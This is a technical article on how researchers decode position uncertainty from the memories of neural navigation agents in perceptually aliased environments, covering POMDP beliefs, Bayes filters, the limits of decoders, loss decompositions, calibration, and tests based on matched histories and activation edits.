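# Decoding position uncertainty from navigation agents in places that look alike

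## Places that look the same and the beliefs they call for

Position uncertainty arises when everything a navigator has seen and done fits more than one location. It can affect a robot in an office block with identical floors, a rat in a maze with two matching arms, or a simulated agent that a neural network steers through look-alike corridors. In the 1990s, roboticists wrote programs that represented this uncertainty explicitly, as a list of possible locations with a probability for each. A neural network that learns to navigate isn't given such a list. It carries a vector of numbers from step to step, and training determines what the numbers represent. To find out whether the vector contains anything like the roboticists' list, researchers train a second model, called a decoder, to predict positions or probabilities from it.

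Such work can find three different things that are easy to confuse. The vector may contain information about position, which lets a decoder predict the agent's coordinates better than it could without the vector. It may contain uncertainty about position, in which case the vector differs between an agent with two plausible positions and an agent with one. It may also contain a map, a record of where walls and openings lie. A good score on one of these does not establish the others. For example, a network could locate an agent to within half a metre on average without encoding how reliable that estimate is at any given moment.

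### Two squares that need different moves

Perceptual aliasing occurs when different places, or different poses, give an agent the same observation. (A pose is a position together with a heading.) A standard small example is Woods101, a grid maze from the early 1990s:

```
O O O O O O O
O . a . b . O
O . O . O . O
O . O F O . O
O O O O O O O
```

The letter O marks an obstacle, F marks the food, and the agent starts each trial on a random free square. It sees only the eight squares around it and can move to any of them that is free. The shortest route to the food begins with a step south-east from square a and a step south-west from square b. But the agent's input is the same in both squares: a wall to the north, free squares to the west and east, an obstacle directly south and free squares on the two southern diagonals.

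An agent without memory picks its move from the current observation alone, so it must do the same thing at a and at b. If it goes south-east, it gets closer to the food from a, but from b it enters the right-hand arm. The only way out is back through b, where it goes south-east again, so it loops forever and never reaches the food from four of the ten starting squares. No other fixed choice helps, because every move that brings the agent closer to the food from one of the two squares takes it into a dead-end arm from the other. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain that fixed rules from observation to action tend to get stuck in loops and that some randomness does better. In Woods101, an agent that tosses a coin between south-east and south-west reaches the food in 4.3 steps on average, counting out the possibilities,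 compared with 2.7 for an agent that can always see which square it is on.

*Learning classifier systems with memory condition to solve non-Markov problems* (Zang, Li and Wang, 2012) gives the optimum for the maze as 2.9 steps. This is 0.2 more than the all-seeing agent needs, because an agent that starts on a or b has no earlier observations to remember and must guess its first step. In the paper's experiments, a rule-learning system without memory failed on the maze, while a version that could consult a short list of recent observations came close to the optimum within 6,500 learning trials.

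An agent needs very little memory to solve Woods101 optimally. *Discrete and fuzzy dynamical genetic programming in the XCSF learning classifier system* (2012) puts the requirement at two internal states, and cites an earlier system that reached the optimum with a one-bit register. One bit can record which arm the agent last came out of. An agent can therefore perform optimally without storing anything we would ordinarily call a probability, so success in an ambiguous maze is weak evidence that a navigator weighs hypotheses.

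The bottom squares of the two arms also look the same, but the aliasing there is harmless, since north is the right move in both. Some definitions exclude such cases. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* reserves the term for situations that look alike but require different responses, such as a robot that sees only forward and should back up only if a battery charger is behind it. The older definition by Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, more broadly covers any overlap between states of the world in the agent's internal representation. The broad definition is more useful for questions about uncertainty, because an agent at the bottom of an arm is equally unsure of its position whether or not that affects which move is best.

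How much aliasing an agent can tolerate depends on what it has to do. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) considers a maze of the same shape with four moves instead of eight, and finds that four distinct observations, one for each direction, are enough for optimal behaviour on the ten squares outside the goal. That result assumes the right moves are already known. Aliasing can also prevent an agent from learning them. In an example from Whitehead and Ballard, an agent walks along a row of states numbered 0 to 6 with a goal at the right-hand end, so "right" is always the correct move, but states 2 and 5 look alike. The learning algorithm estimates a value for each observation, and the value of the shared observation falls between the true values of the two states. State 4, one step before state 5, receives a discounted version of that value. From state 3, a step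 back to state 2 therefore looks better than a step forward to state 4. A learner that starts with the correct policy drifts away from it, and Whitehead and Ballard show that it then oscillates among policies without settling.

### The belief and how to update it

Researchers usually formalize these problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A POMDP consists of a set of states (for a navigator, mostly poses), a set of actions, a table of probabilities for where each action leads from each state, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives an observation rather than the state itself, and a second table gives the probability of each observation in each state. Aliasing occurs when two states have identical rows in that second table.

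An agent's history, all its observations and actions up to now, grows with every step. Kaelbling and colleagues replace it with a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history. If the model of the world is correct and the belief is computed correctly, the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail of the past would improve a prediction of the present state or raise the agent's expected reward.

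The Bayes filter keeps the belief up to date from the old belief b, the latest action a and the latest observation o. It first predicts, using the motion model:

b⁻(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Then it multiplies each state's probability by the likelihood of the observation in that state, and normalises so that the total is 1:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) · b⁻(s′) / Σᵤ P(o | u) · b⁻(u)

Researchers call this kind of calculation, which uses the agent's own history and a correct model of the world, an ideal observer. They can use it as a standard for measuring a learned agent.

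An observation can carry information even when many places share it. Kaelbling and colleagues use a row of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and an agent that bumps into the end stays where it is. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each of squares 1, 2 and 4. If it moves east and does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The belief shifts toward square 4 even though the agent saw only the view that the three squares share, because an agent that had started on square 2 would probably have reached the goal by then.

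A simpler case is enough for most of what follows. Corridors A and B look identical until the exit, and the agent starts in either with probability 1/2. While it walks, every observation is equally likely in both corridors, the likelihoods cancel when the filter normalises, and the belief stays at 0.5 however long the walk takes. At the exit there is a sensor that reads red with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and green otherwise. After one red reading the belief in A is

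(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and after a second it is (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 16/17, or about 0.94. Each red reading multiplies the odds in favour of A by four. This assumes that the sensor's errors are independent given the corridor; if one faulty lamp caused both readings, the second would count for less.

Entropy expresses the remaining uncertainty in one number. For a belief with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit when two places are equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain of its place.

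| Readings at the exit | Odds, A to B | Belief in A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| red | 4 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 bits |
| red, red | 16 : 1 | 0.94 | 0.32 bits |
| red, green | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 1 bit |

New evidence reduces entropy on average, but a particular reading can raise it, as in the last row. A memory in which confidence merely grew with the number of steps would look right in many experiments but be wrong in this case.

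### Why one best guess misleads

If corridor A is at x = 0 m and corridor B is at x = 4 m, with a solid wall between them, the mean of the belief before any reading at the exit is 2 m, which is inside the wall, where the agent cannot be. Squared error still favors this estimate. An estimate of 2 m is always off by 2 m, for a mean squared error of 4 m², whereas an estimate of 0 m is exactly right half the time and off by 4 m otherwise, for 8 m². A Gaussian distribution with the same mean also peaks inside the wall. The belief is multimodal, with two separate peaks, and only a description that allows both peaks can represent it.

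Reporting the most probable place avoids the wall but discards the confidence. Beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 in A yield the same report, yet they can call for different actions. The tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates this. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it (a penalty of 100) and one with a reward of 10. It can listen for the tiger at a penalty of 1, and what it hears is correct 85 per cent of the time. At even odds, opening a door yields −45 on average, so the agent should listen. The best long-run plan is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1. If the accuracy falls to 65 per cent, the required lead rises to five. A single sound is enough to determine the best guess about where the tiger is. Further sounds on the same side change only the confidence, which the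 agent needs to decide whether to open a door.

The controller that carries out this plan is only a small counter. It stores no probabilities, but each value of the count corresponds to exactly one belief, so someone who knew the problem could determine the belief from the count. A memory can therefore represent a belief without storing explicit probabilities.

Tracking several location hypotheses took practical form in robotics. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011), in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, illustrate it with a robot in a hallway with several doors. The robot has a map but no information about its position, so its belief starts out uniform over all positions. When its sensors register a door, the belief rises next to every door on the map. As the robot drives a metre forward, the peaks shift with it and spread slightly because its wheels slip. When it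 detects a door again, only one of the shifted peaks lies beside a door, and most of the probability concentrates there.

Many earlier systems used the Kalman filter, which represents the robot's position as a single Gaussian. This works for tracking a robot from a roughly known start, but it cannot represent several distinct hypotheses and typically cannot recover once the robot is lost. Fox and colleagues instead divided the space of poses into a fine grid, with cells usually 10 to 40 cm wide and spanning 2 or 5 degrees, and assigned each cell a probability. Their method ran on Rhino and Minerva, two robots that gave museum tours in Bonn and Washington, DC. Its drawback is the size of the grid, since a hall 20 m square needs 720,000 cells at a resolution of 20 cm and 5 degrees.

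Particle filters reduce computation by replacing the grid with a few hundred or a few thousand sample poses. The filter moves each sample according to the motion model, weights it by the likelihood of the latest observation, and makes more copies of high-weight samples for the next round. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller note that in large problems, computing or even representing a full belief becomes intractable, though an approximate one can often stay fairly close to it. It would be unreasonable to expect a more accurate belief from a neural network with a few hundred memory units.

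### Lost in a known place, or in an unknown one

The robot in the hallway had a map but was uncertain of its pose, a problem called localisation. An agent can also know its pose but be uncertain of the layout, such as whether the passage round the next corner is open. Reducing this uncertainty is called mapping. The result is often an occupancy map, a grid that marks which parts of the surroundings are free to move through. To represent uncertainty, the map can hold a probability for each cell.

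The two-corridor arithmetic applies to beliefs about either pose or layout. The 0.8 is a belief about pose if A and B are corridors in one building and the agent has the floor plan, but about layout if they are two different buildings and the agent stands just inside the door of one of them. The tiger problem also involves a belief about layout, since the agent's position is never in doubt. A researcher who extracts 0.8 from a network's memory therefore has to check the experiment's design to learn which kind of belief it is.

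When pose and layout are both unknown, the problem is simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). Suppose an agent walking through an unfamiliar building reaches a junction that looks like one it passed earlier. Either the corridor is a loop and the agent is back at the old junction, or the corridor is straight and the building has two such junctions. If these are equally likely, separate beliefs about pose (old junction or new) and layout (loop or straight) would each be 50/50. Multiplying them would assign 1/4 to each of four combinations, including a return to the old junction along a straight corridor, which is impossible. The belief therefore has to cover pose and layout jointly, and separate decoders for pose and map would miss how the two are related.

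### Recurrent memory and decoders

Most navigation experiments study recurrent networks. A recurrent network keeps a vector h as its memory and at every step computes a new one from the old one and the latest input, roughly h′ = f(h, a, o). Training adjusts the function f. Two common designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), have gates that regulate how much of the old vector survives each step. The Bayes filter has the same outward form, with the belief in place of h, so a recurrent network can carry a belief. But the architecture doesn't require it to, and training may produce something simpler, like the single bit in Woods101.

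Training can even make a network's memory lose distinctions that are present in its inputs, so it isn't safe to assume that the memory separates two states just because the inputs do. In *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs*, El Asri and Trischler (2019) used reinforcement learning to train small LSTMs and GRUs on a maze with three states, each of which gave the network a different input. Two of the states had the same best action. With the simplest version of the training method, the LSTM missed the optimal policy in 14 of 50 runs and the GRU in 10. In the failed run they plotted, the memory vectors for the two states had become practically identical. When they changed the rewards so that the two states called for different actions, the failures fell to 0 for the LSTM and 4 for the GRU. These memories had only two dimensions, so the rates may not carry over to larger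 networks.

A decoder is a separate model that takes the frozen memory vector as its input and learns to predict a chosen quantity, without changing the agent. Its output format and training objective limit what it can detect. If it outputs a single coordinate and its training penalises squared error, an agent that could equally be in either corridor will appear to be at 2 m, inside the wall, even if its memory represents both possibilities perfectly. A decoder that outputs a probability for every location can show two peaks, but these may reflect the decoder's failure to extract information that the memory contains.

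## What a decoder can show about an agent's uncertainty

Only part of a decoder's output reflects the agent. The rest comes from the decoder's format and training, and much of the theory below is about separating the two. Even after we separate them, the decoder can still show two equal peaks when the memory it reads is empty.

### What each output format can express

Take the two corridors again, with A at 0 m, B at 4 m and a sensor at the exit that is right 80 per cent of the time. A decoder that outputs one coordinate and trains on squared error converges on the mean position given the memory, which is how it ends up inside the wall. A decoder that outputs a single Gaussian, and trains to give the true position a high probability under it, converges on the mean and the standard deviation. A softmax decoder divides space into cells and outputs a probability for each, and its loss is the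 negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true cell. If the memory contains the ideal belief and the decoders extract it perfectly, they output the following:

| Readings | Squared error | Single Gaussian | Softmax (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 m | 2.0 ± 2.0 m | 0.50, 0.50 |
| red | 0.8 m | 0.8 ± 1.6 m | 0.80, 0.20 |
| red, red | 0.24 m | 0.24 ± 0.94 m | 0.94, 0.06 |

The Gaussian's spread shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, so this decoder captures how uncertain the agent is, but not the shape of the distribution over possible positions. It can give the same 2 m spread around the middle of the wall whether the agent has narrowed its position to two similar-looking places on either side or could be anywhere within about 3.5 m of that point.

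With only two possible places, someone who knows the layout can recover the agent's belief from a single decoded coordinate. If corridor A is at 0 m and corridor B is at 4 m, a mean of 0.8 m must come from a belief of 0.8 in A. With a third corridor at 2 m, the coordinate is ambiguous, because a mean of 2 m could come from certainty about the middle corridor or from an even split between the outer two.

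A softmax avoids this problem but treats its cells as unrelated categories. Putting all the probability on the wrong cell costs the same whether that cell is next door or at the far end of the building. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, used a decoder of this kind. They cut position and heading into discrete bins and trained a small network to classify the pose from the memory. A mixture density decoder does without the grid. It outputs several Gaussians, each with its own weight w, centre μ and spread σ, all computed from the memory m:

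q(x | m) = Σₖ wₖ(m) · N(x; μₖ(m), σₖ(m))

The researcher has to choose the number of Gaussians in advance, and if there are too few, separate places end up sharing one.

Some designs build the format into the agent. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces a recurrent agent's opaque memory with a location statistic and an uncertainty statistic, which are inputs to the layers that choose actions. If the location statistic is a point on the floor plan, the agent can't represent two peaks. But if training determines what the statistic measures, one number might still encode how the agent's belief is divided between two corridors, as the mean does in the table.

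When a researcher can compute the ideal belief, they can train the decoder to predict that belief instead of the true position. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using transformers trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence. They generated the sequences from a process with known hidden states, computed the ideal belief after every sequence, and fitted a linear regression from the network's internal activations to those beliefs. Squared error causes no problem here, because averaging the ideal beliefs over all histories that lead to the same memory m gives exactly p(x | m), the distribution a softmax decoder estimates from true positions. The belief is also a less noisy target than the true position, which is one random draw from it.

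As a control, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the sequences. The regression then mapped every sequence to the middle of the range, so the good fit hadn't come merely from projecting a 64-dimensional space onto a convenient shape.

### Splitting the loss into its sources

Write X for the position, Y for the history, M for the memory and q for the decoder's output. The network computes M from Y, so M cannot contain anything about the position that Y lacks. At any one step,

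−log q(X | M) = −log p(X | Y) + log [p(X | Y) / p(X | M)] + log [p(X | M) / q(X | M)]

since the added terms cancel. The average over many episodes is

E[−log q(X | M)] = H(X | Y) + E KL(p(X | Y) ‖ p(X | M)) + E KL(p(X | M) ‖ q(X | M))

Here KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using q when p is correct. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

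H(X | Y) is the ideal observer's expected loss, which no agent can beat. The first divergence equals H(X | M) − H(X | Y), the information about position that the history contains but the memory doesn't. The second measures how far the decoder falls short of the best possible use of the memory. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) separates out the decoder's contribution to the loss in the same way for language models.

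If the decoder's expected loss on new episodes equals the ideal observer's, both divergences must be zero, so p(X | Y) = p(X | M) for every history the agent actually meets. The belief over position is then a function of the memory, however the network encodes it. If the decoder's loss is higher, the excess is only an upper limit on the information the memory has lost, because a better decoder might reduce the excess.

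This is why Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing decoder available, however complex. Researchers often prefer simple decoders because they worry that a complex one learns the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned, but Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between the two. They also prove an awkward consequence of this view: if a language model gives every sentence its own set of vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

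The same would hold for a navigator whose memory simply recorded every sensor reading. It would pass the loss test, since the belief can be computed from the readings, but a strong decoder would be doing the Bayesian arithmetic. Researchers should therefore use the strongest decoder to test whether the memory has lost anything. A weak decoder, such as a linear map that couldn't combine the evidence itself, is more informative about whether the agent has already combined it into a belief.

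An average loss can hide rare failures. Suppose the memory goes wrong in one episode in a hundred, and in that episode the decoder outputs 0.8 when the ideal belief is 0.5. The divergence in that episode is 0.32 bits, but it adds only 0.003 bits to the average. A researcher who cares about ambiguous moments has to report the loss at those moments separately.

A decoder can also reach a low loss using only information about what the agent currently sees. Pimentel and colleagues handle the corresponding problem in language by subtracting the information that a simpler representation already provides. They found that the language model BERT gave more information about parts of speech than a context-free code for each word in only five of eleven languages. *Conditional probing* (2021) likewise measures what a representation adds beyond a baseline. For a navigator, the natural baseline is the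 current view. One decoder gets the view alone, a second gets the view and the memory, and the difference between their losses is what the memory contributes.

The result covers only what the decoder predicts. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary that predicts the entire future as well as the full history does. An agent's memory could match the ideal observer on position and still fail to meet this definition, for instance if it no longer encoded which doors are locked.

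### Two peaks from an empty memory

If the agent's memory is replaced with a vector of zeros, a softmax decoder trained on episodes split equally between corridors A and B learns those frequencies and outputs 0.5 for each corridor. Its loss before any sensor reading is 1 bit, the same as the ideal observer's, so by the standard of the last section nothing is missing from the memory. Yet both peaks in the output come from the decoder's weights. In a stretch where every history leads to the same belief, any memory passes the loss test, including an empty one.

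A balanced read-out therefore does not distinguish an agent that holds both hypotheses from one whose memory lacks the distinction between the corridors. An agent that guesses confidently can also produce a balanced read-out. Suppose a chance event during the walk, such as whether the agent brushed a wall, puts the memory into an "A" state in half the episodes and a "B" state in the rest, regardless of which corridor the agent is in. The agent then acts as if it were certain, but both states occur equally often in both corridors, so the decoder learns to output 0.5 for either state.

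In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, an agent started at random in one of two parallel hallways, and the read-out covered both until the agent came near the exit. Guo and colleagues say that the representation cannot distinguish the hallways, and they also count this as evidence that the representation encodes uncertainty. The result fits both descriptions, which makes them easy to confuse. The read-out narrowed to the correct hallway as soon as the agent could see out, but a network with no memory of the walk could do that too if the view at the exit differs between the hallways.

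High mutual information between an agent's memory and the ideal belief also doesn't show that the memory represents uncertainty. Mutual information is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) estimates it in tasks that include a T-shaped maze with a corridor of length 50, where a sign at the start shows which way the treasure lies. The estimate reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of log₂ 102 = 6.67 for the maze's 102 non-terminal states. But in this version of the maze every move succeeds and the sign is always right, so the ideal belief puts all its probability on one state at every step. The belief therefore contains no uncertainty for the memory to represent, and the 6.5 bits are information about which state the agent is in.

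### A calibrated decoder that is wrong about every history

If the agent takes two readings at the exit but its memory keeps only the second, the best possible decoder for this memory outputs a belief of 0.8 in A if that reading is red and 0.2 if it is green.

| Readings | Share of episodes | Ideal belief in A | Decoder's output | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.117 bits |
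| green, red | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.322 bits |
| red, green | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.322 bits |
| green, green | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.117 bits |

The decoder's output is wrong in every row, yet the decoder is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. Exactly 80 per cent of the episodes in which it outputs 0.8 take place in corridor A, because its overconfidence after green and red cancels its underconfidence after red and red.

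Accuracy doesn't reveal the fault either. A navigator that always follows the last reading picks the correct corridor 80 per cent of the time. The ideal observer is right in 16 out of 17 cases when the readings agree and in half the cases when they differ, which also averages to 80 per cent. It can use the second reading to judge when to trust its guess, but not to guess correctly more often.

The log loss does show the difference, at 0.72 bits for the decoder and 0.54 bits for the ideal observer. The gap of 0.18 bits is the mean of the last column, weighted by the share of episodes, and all of it is information that the memory has lost. Regression on the ideal belief would also detect the fault, but the last reading accounts for 68 per cent of the variance in that belief, and a reader could easily mistake an R² of 0.68 for a sign of a fairly good representation.

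Statisticians know this problem from the study of classifiers. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a medical test that assigns a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6. The test is calibrated if 60 per cent of them have cancer, even if everyone in one half of the group has it and only 20 per cent of the other half do. The paper divides the excess loss into a calibration loss, which comes from scores that are wrong on average, and a grouping loss, which comes from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. The two-reading decoder has a calibration loss of zero and a grouping loss of 0.18 bits. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes the grouping loss as information lost between the input and the score, and notes that recalibrating the scores cannot directly reduce it.

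The Brier score, which squares the errors in the probabilities, can be divided in the same way as the log loss, with squared distance replacing the KL divergence (*Rethinking Early Stopping*, 2025). In the example, the Brier score is 0.32 for the decoder and 0.235 for the ideal observer, a gap of 0.085.

Computing the gap directly requires the ideal beliefs, which are often unavailable outside small simulations. Perez-Lebel and colleagues get a lower bound without them. They take the cases that received the same score, split them by some feature of the input, and check whether the outcomes differ between the groups. Here a researcher could take all the episodes in which the decoder outputs 0.8 and split them by the first reading. The agent would be in A in 94 per cent of the episodes that began with red and in 50 per cent of those that began with green. This split reveals the whole gap because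 the first reading is all that the memory has lost. In a rich environment the researcher has to guess which features of the past matter, and a wrong guess would miss the loss.

### Tests that tell the possibilities apart

These tests make the ideal belief vary while keeping fixed whatever else could drive the decoder's output.

Unequal priors are the simplest case, but the prior has to change between episodes, and the agent has to learn it from something it can no longer see. If the agent starts in A in 80 per cent of all episodes, the decoder learns that figure from its training data and outputs 0.8 even from an empty memory. Suppose instead that a triangle at the entrance means that A has probability 0.8 and a circle means 0.2. During the featureless walk afterwards, the decoder outputs 0.8 or 0.2 if the agent's memory has kept the prior, and 0.5 if the memory is empty.

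Such a memory might contain only a picture of the triangle. A researcher can check this by adding a sensor reading. After a triangle followed by a green reading, the correct belief is 0.5 because the two pieces of evidence cancel. If a linear decoder gives the same output for that history as for a fully ambiguous one, the memory probably represents the triangle and the sensor reading on a common scale of odds.

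Graded evidence tests whether the agent's memory accumulates information across readings. For the sequence red, red, green, red, the decoded belief in A should be 0.80, 0.94, 0.80, 0.94 if it does, and 0.80, 0.80, 0.20, 0.80 if the memory holds only the last reading. The two predictions differ most at the third step, where the combined evidence still favours A although the latest reading favours B.

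The hardest test for a memory that merely reflects the present is a matched pair of histories. Both end in the same view but call for different beliefs, as red–red and green–red do. If the decoder's output differs between them, the memory has kept information from before the last reading. Ideally, both histories also call for the same next action, because otherwise the difference might reflect only a plan for the next move.

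Shai and colleagues faced the same difficulty with symbol sequences. Their transformer was trained only to predict the next symbol, so anything in its activations might have been just that prediction. To avoid this, they chose a process with 36 distinct beliefs, many of which lead to the same prediction. The distances between the decoded beliefs matched the distances between the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol predictions. So the network had preserved distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next symbol. However, the regression succeeded only when it combined the activations of all the layers, because the final layer alone did not contain the full set of beliefs. A decoder attached to a single layer could therefore miss a belief that the network represents.

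Not every process allows this comparison. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that in Mess3, a widely used three-state process, the belief and the next-symbol prediction are linear functions of each other, so no linear decoder can tell which of them a network represents. A navigation task has the same problem if each belief about position corresponds to a different prediction of the next view. A better decoder can't fix this, so the experiment needs a different environment.

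Matched pairs can also test whether the memory holds anything besides the belief. Red–green and green–red call for the same belief, so a memory that held only the belief would be identical after both. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) generalize this test in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. They train one network to map the agent's memory to the ideal belief and another to map the ideal belief back to the memory. For each direction, they measure how far the mapped state is from the real one and how much reward changes when actions come from the mapped state. A memory that recorded the order of the readings would do well in the first direction and badly in the second. They found that a conventional recurrent agent could reach the optimal policy on a simple gambling task even though its memory was not equivalent to the ideal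 belief by this test. An agent's memory can represent uncertainty without being equivalent to the ideal belief, because it can contain the belief along with other details.

A cue that appears late in a walk can show whether the agent's memory has kept alternative positions up to date. The cue should identify the corridor but not the position along it. Suppose an agent starts either at the western end of corridor A or one metre from the western end of corridor B. After walking w metres, it is at w in A or at w + 1 in B. A lamp then lights up in a colour that identifies the corridor. If the memory has updated both hypotheses, the decoded position is right at once whichever colour appears. If it has dropped one, the agent has to find its position again when that corridor's colour appears. A cue that reveals the full pose, such as a unique painting on the wall, does not test this, because the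 agent needs no memory to use it.

### Changing the memory to change the route

All these tests show that information is present, but they don't show whether the agent uses it. *Investigating the representation of uncertainty in neuronal circuits* describes Bayesian decoding, a neuroscience approach for studying what a downstream brain area could extract from the activity of an upstream one. In an artificial navigator, the downstream part is the set of layers that turn the memory into a move. A researcher can edit the memory to test directly what those layers respond to.

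In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied the transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3. They fitted the usual linear regression from the activations to the ideal belief, and it decoded the belief almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.000095. But when they used the regression to edit the activations so that the decoded belief took a new value, the network's prediction hardly changed.

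The cause lies in how ordinary regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the activations the weight is

w = cov / (var + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance of that direction with the target, var is its variance, n is the number of samples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero, so a direction in which the activations barely vary can receive an enormous weight from a tiny covariance. In the Mess3 network a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ took 91.5 per cent of the squared weight, and the network ignored it.

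A penalty of λ = 0.1 made the decoding error about 40 times larger, but the error after an edit fell from 0.214 to 0.002 because the penalised decoder had found directions that the network uses. Testing on new data would not have revealed that the unpenalised decoder had missed these directions, since it still decoded a held-out part of the sequences about ten times more accurately than the penalised one. Emneby and colleagues therefore choose the penalty by the effect of the edits. They tried the method on only one other network, the language model Llama-2-7B, where the best penalised decoder gave partial control.

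If an edit has no effect, the decoder may have picked the wrong direction in a network that does use the belief. A successful edit can also mislead if it pushes the activations to values that never occur naturally. Copying activations from another real history guards against this. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, did this with transformers that predict the joint behaviour of two interacting simulated agents. They replaced the part of the activations that represents the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different sequence. This moved the network's predictions about 98 per cent of the way from their unedited values to the Bayesian answer for the new belief. When they blended the old and new activations, the predictions fell in between, as expected if the network represents degrees of belief and not just a choice among labels. The edits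 did not work well for some of the processes they tried.

For a navigator, the corresponding outcome is a change of route. Suppose the agent can go back for another reading for a small penalty, and its best policy is to walk on when its belief in a corridor is 0.94 and go back when it is 0.5. After red–red, a researcher replaces the belief component of the agent's memory with the one recorded after green–red. If that component encodes confidence and the agent relies on it, the agent should go back. If it encodes only the most likely corridor, the agent might switch corridors or carry on, but would have no reason to go back for another reading.

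Where edits are impossible, the next best evidence is a link between decoded uncertainty and behaviour. *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* used brain scans of people judging the direction of moving patterns. It found that the uncertainty decoded from visual cortex predicted how variable their answers were from trial to trial, even after allowing for differences between the stimuli. A decoder that had only learned the average uncertainty of each stimulus could not have produced this result. The result is still a correlation, and something else that varies between trials could affect both the decoded uncertainty and the answers.

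### Both hypotheses at once, or one after the other

A memory might also represent A at one moment and B at the next. If the memory represents A 80 per cent of the time when the belief in A is 0.8, the proportion of time encodes the probability, although an observer has to watch for several steps to estimate it.

A decoder trained during the ambiguous walk cannot detect the alternation. As with the confident guess, the momentary state is unrelated to the true corridor, so the decoder outputs 0.5 throughout. To detect the alternation, a researcher can train the decoder on stretches where the agent has enough evidence to tell which corridor it is in, then apply it to the ambiguous stretches one step at a time. The outputs jump between values near 1 and values near 0 if the memory alternates, and should stay near 0.5 if it holds both hypotheses together. This method relies on the memory using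 a similar code when the agent is certain and when it isn't. The decoder's outputs may mean little if the ambiguous vectors are unlike any in its training data.

In either case the average over the walk is 0.5, so a plot of average probabilities would show the same two equal peaks. To tell the cases apart, the researcher has to look at the distribution of single-step outputs, with steps short enough to fall between switches.

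## Networks trained to predict what they will see

A network that predicts an agent's next views has a reason to keep track of where the agent might be. In the two-corridor example, if the belief in A is b, the next reading at the exit is red with probability

0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.6b

This is 0.50 before any reading, 0.68 after one red reading and 0.76 after two. A network can predict all three correctly only if its memory differs between the three cases, and each prediction corresponds to exactly one value of b. Training requires only a record of what the agent saw and did, without its true position or a reward.

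The argument is weaker before the exit. During the featureless walk the next view is the same in both corridors, so a network could lose a cue from the entrance, such as the triangle that favours A, and still predict every view perfectly until the agent reached the sensor. Training can counteract this by tracing the error at the exit back through the recurrent network to when the cue was visible, or by requiring predictions many steps ahead, so that those made at the entrance already cover the sensor. Guo and colleagues compared networks that predicted one step ahead with others that predicted up to 30, and then decoded the agent's pose from their memories.

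### Three objectives and one decoder

In all their networks for 3D environments, a convolutional network compresses each 84 × 84 colour image into 512 numbers, and a GRU combines these with the previous action to update a memory of another 512 numbers. The networks differ in what they are trained to predict from that memory.

In frame prediction, another network uses the memory and the next action to generate an image of the next view, and the loss compares this image with the real view pixel by pixel. When several views are possible, the best output is their average, which can hide the agent's uncertainty just as a decoded coordinate does. For example, if three corridors lead to a black, a grey and a white door, the average image shows a grey door both when the agent is certain to reach the grey one and when it is equally likely to reach the black or the white one.

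Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) doesn't produce an image. During training, a program picks a step in an episode and a random number k up to some maximum. It takes the view that the agent really had k steps later and a decoy view from elsewhere in the training batch. A small classifier then receives the memory and one of the two views, and outputs the probability that this view is the real one. With equal numbers of real views and decoys, the best possible output for a view o is

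P(o | history) / [P(o | history) + P(o)]

where P(o) is the frequency of that view in the data as a whole. If each of the three doors is equally common, the score for the grey door is 0.75 when the agent is certain to reach it and 0 when only the black and the white door remain possible. CPC can therefore separate the two cases that frame prediction confuses. Its weakness is that the classifier only has to beat the decoys, so the memory can omit any detail that doesn't help to do that.

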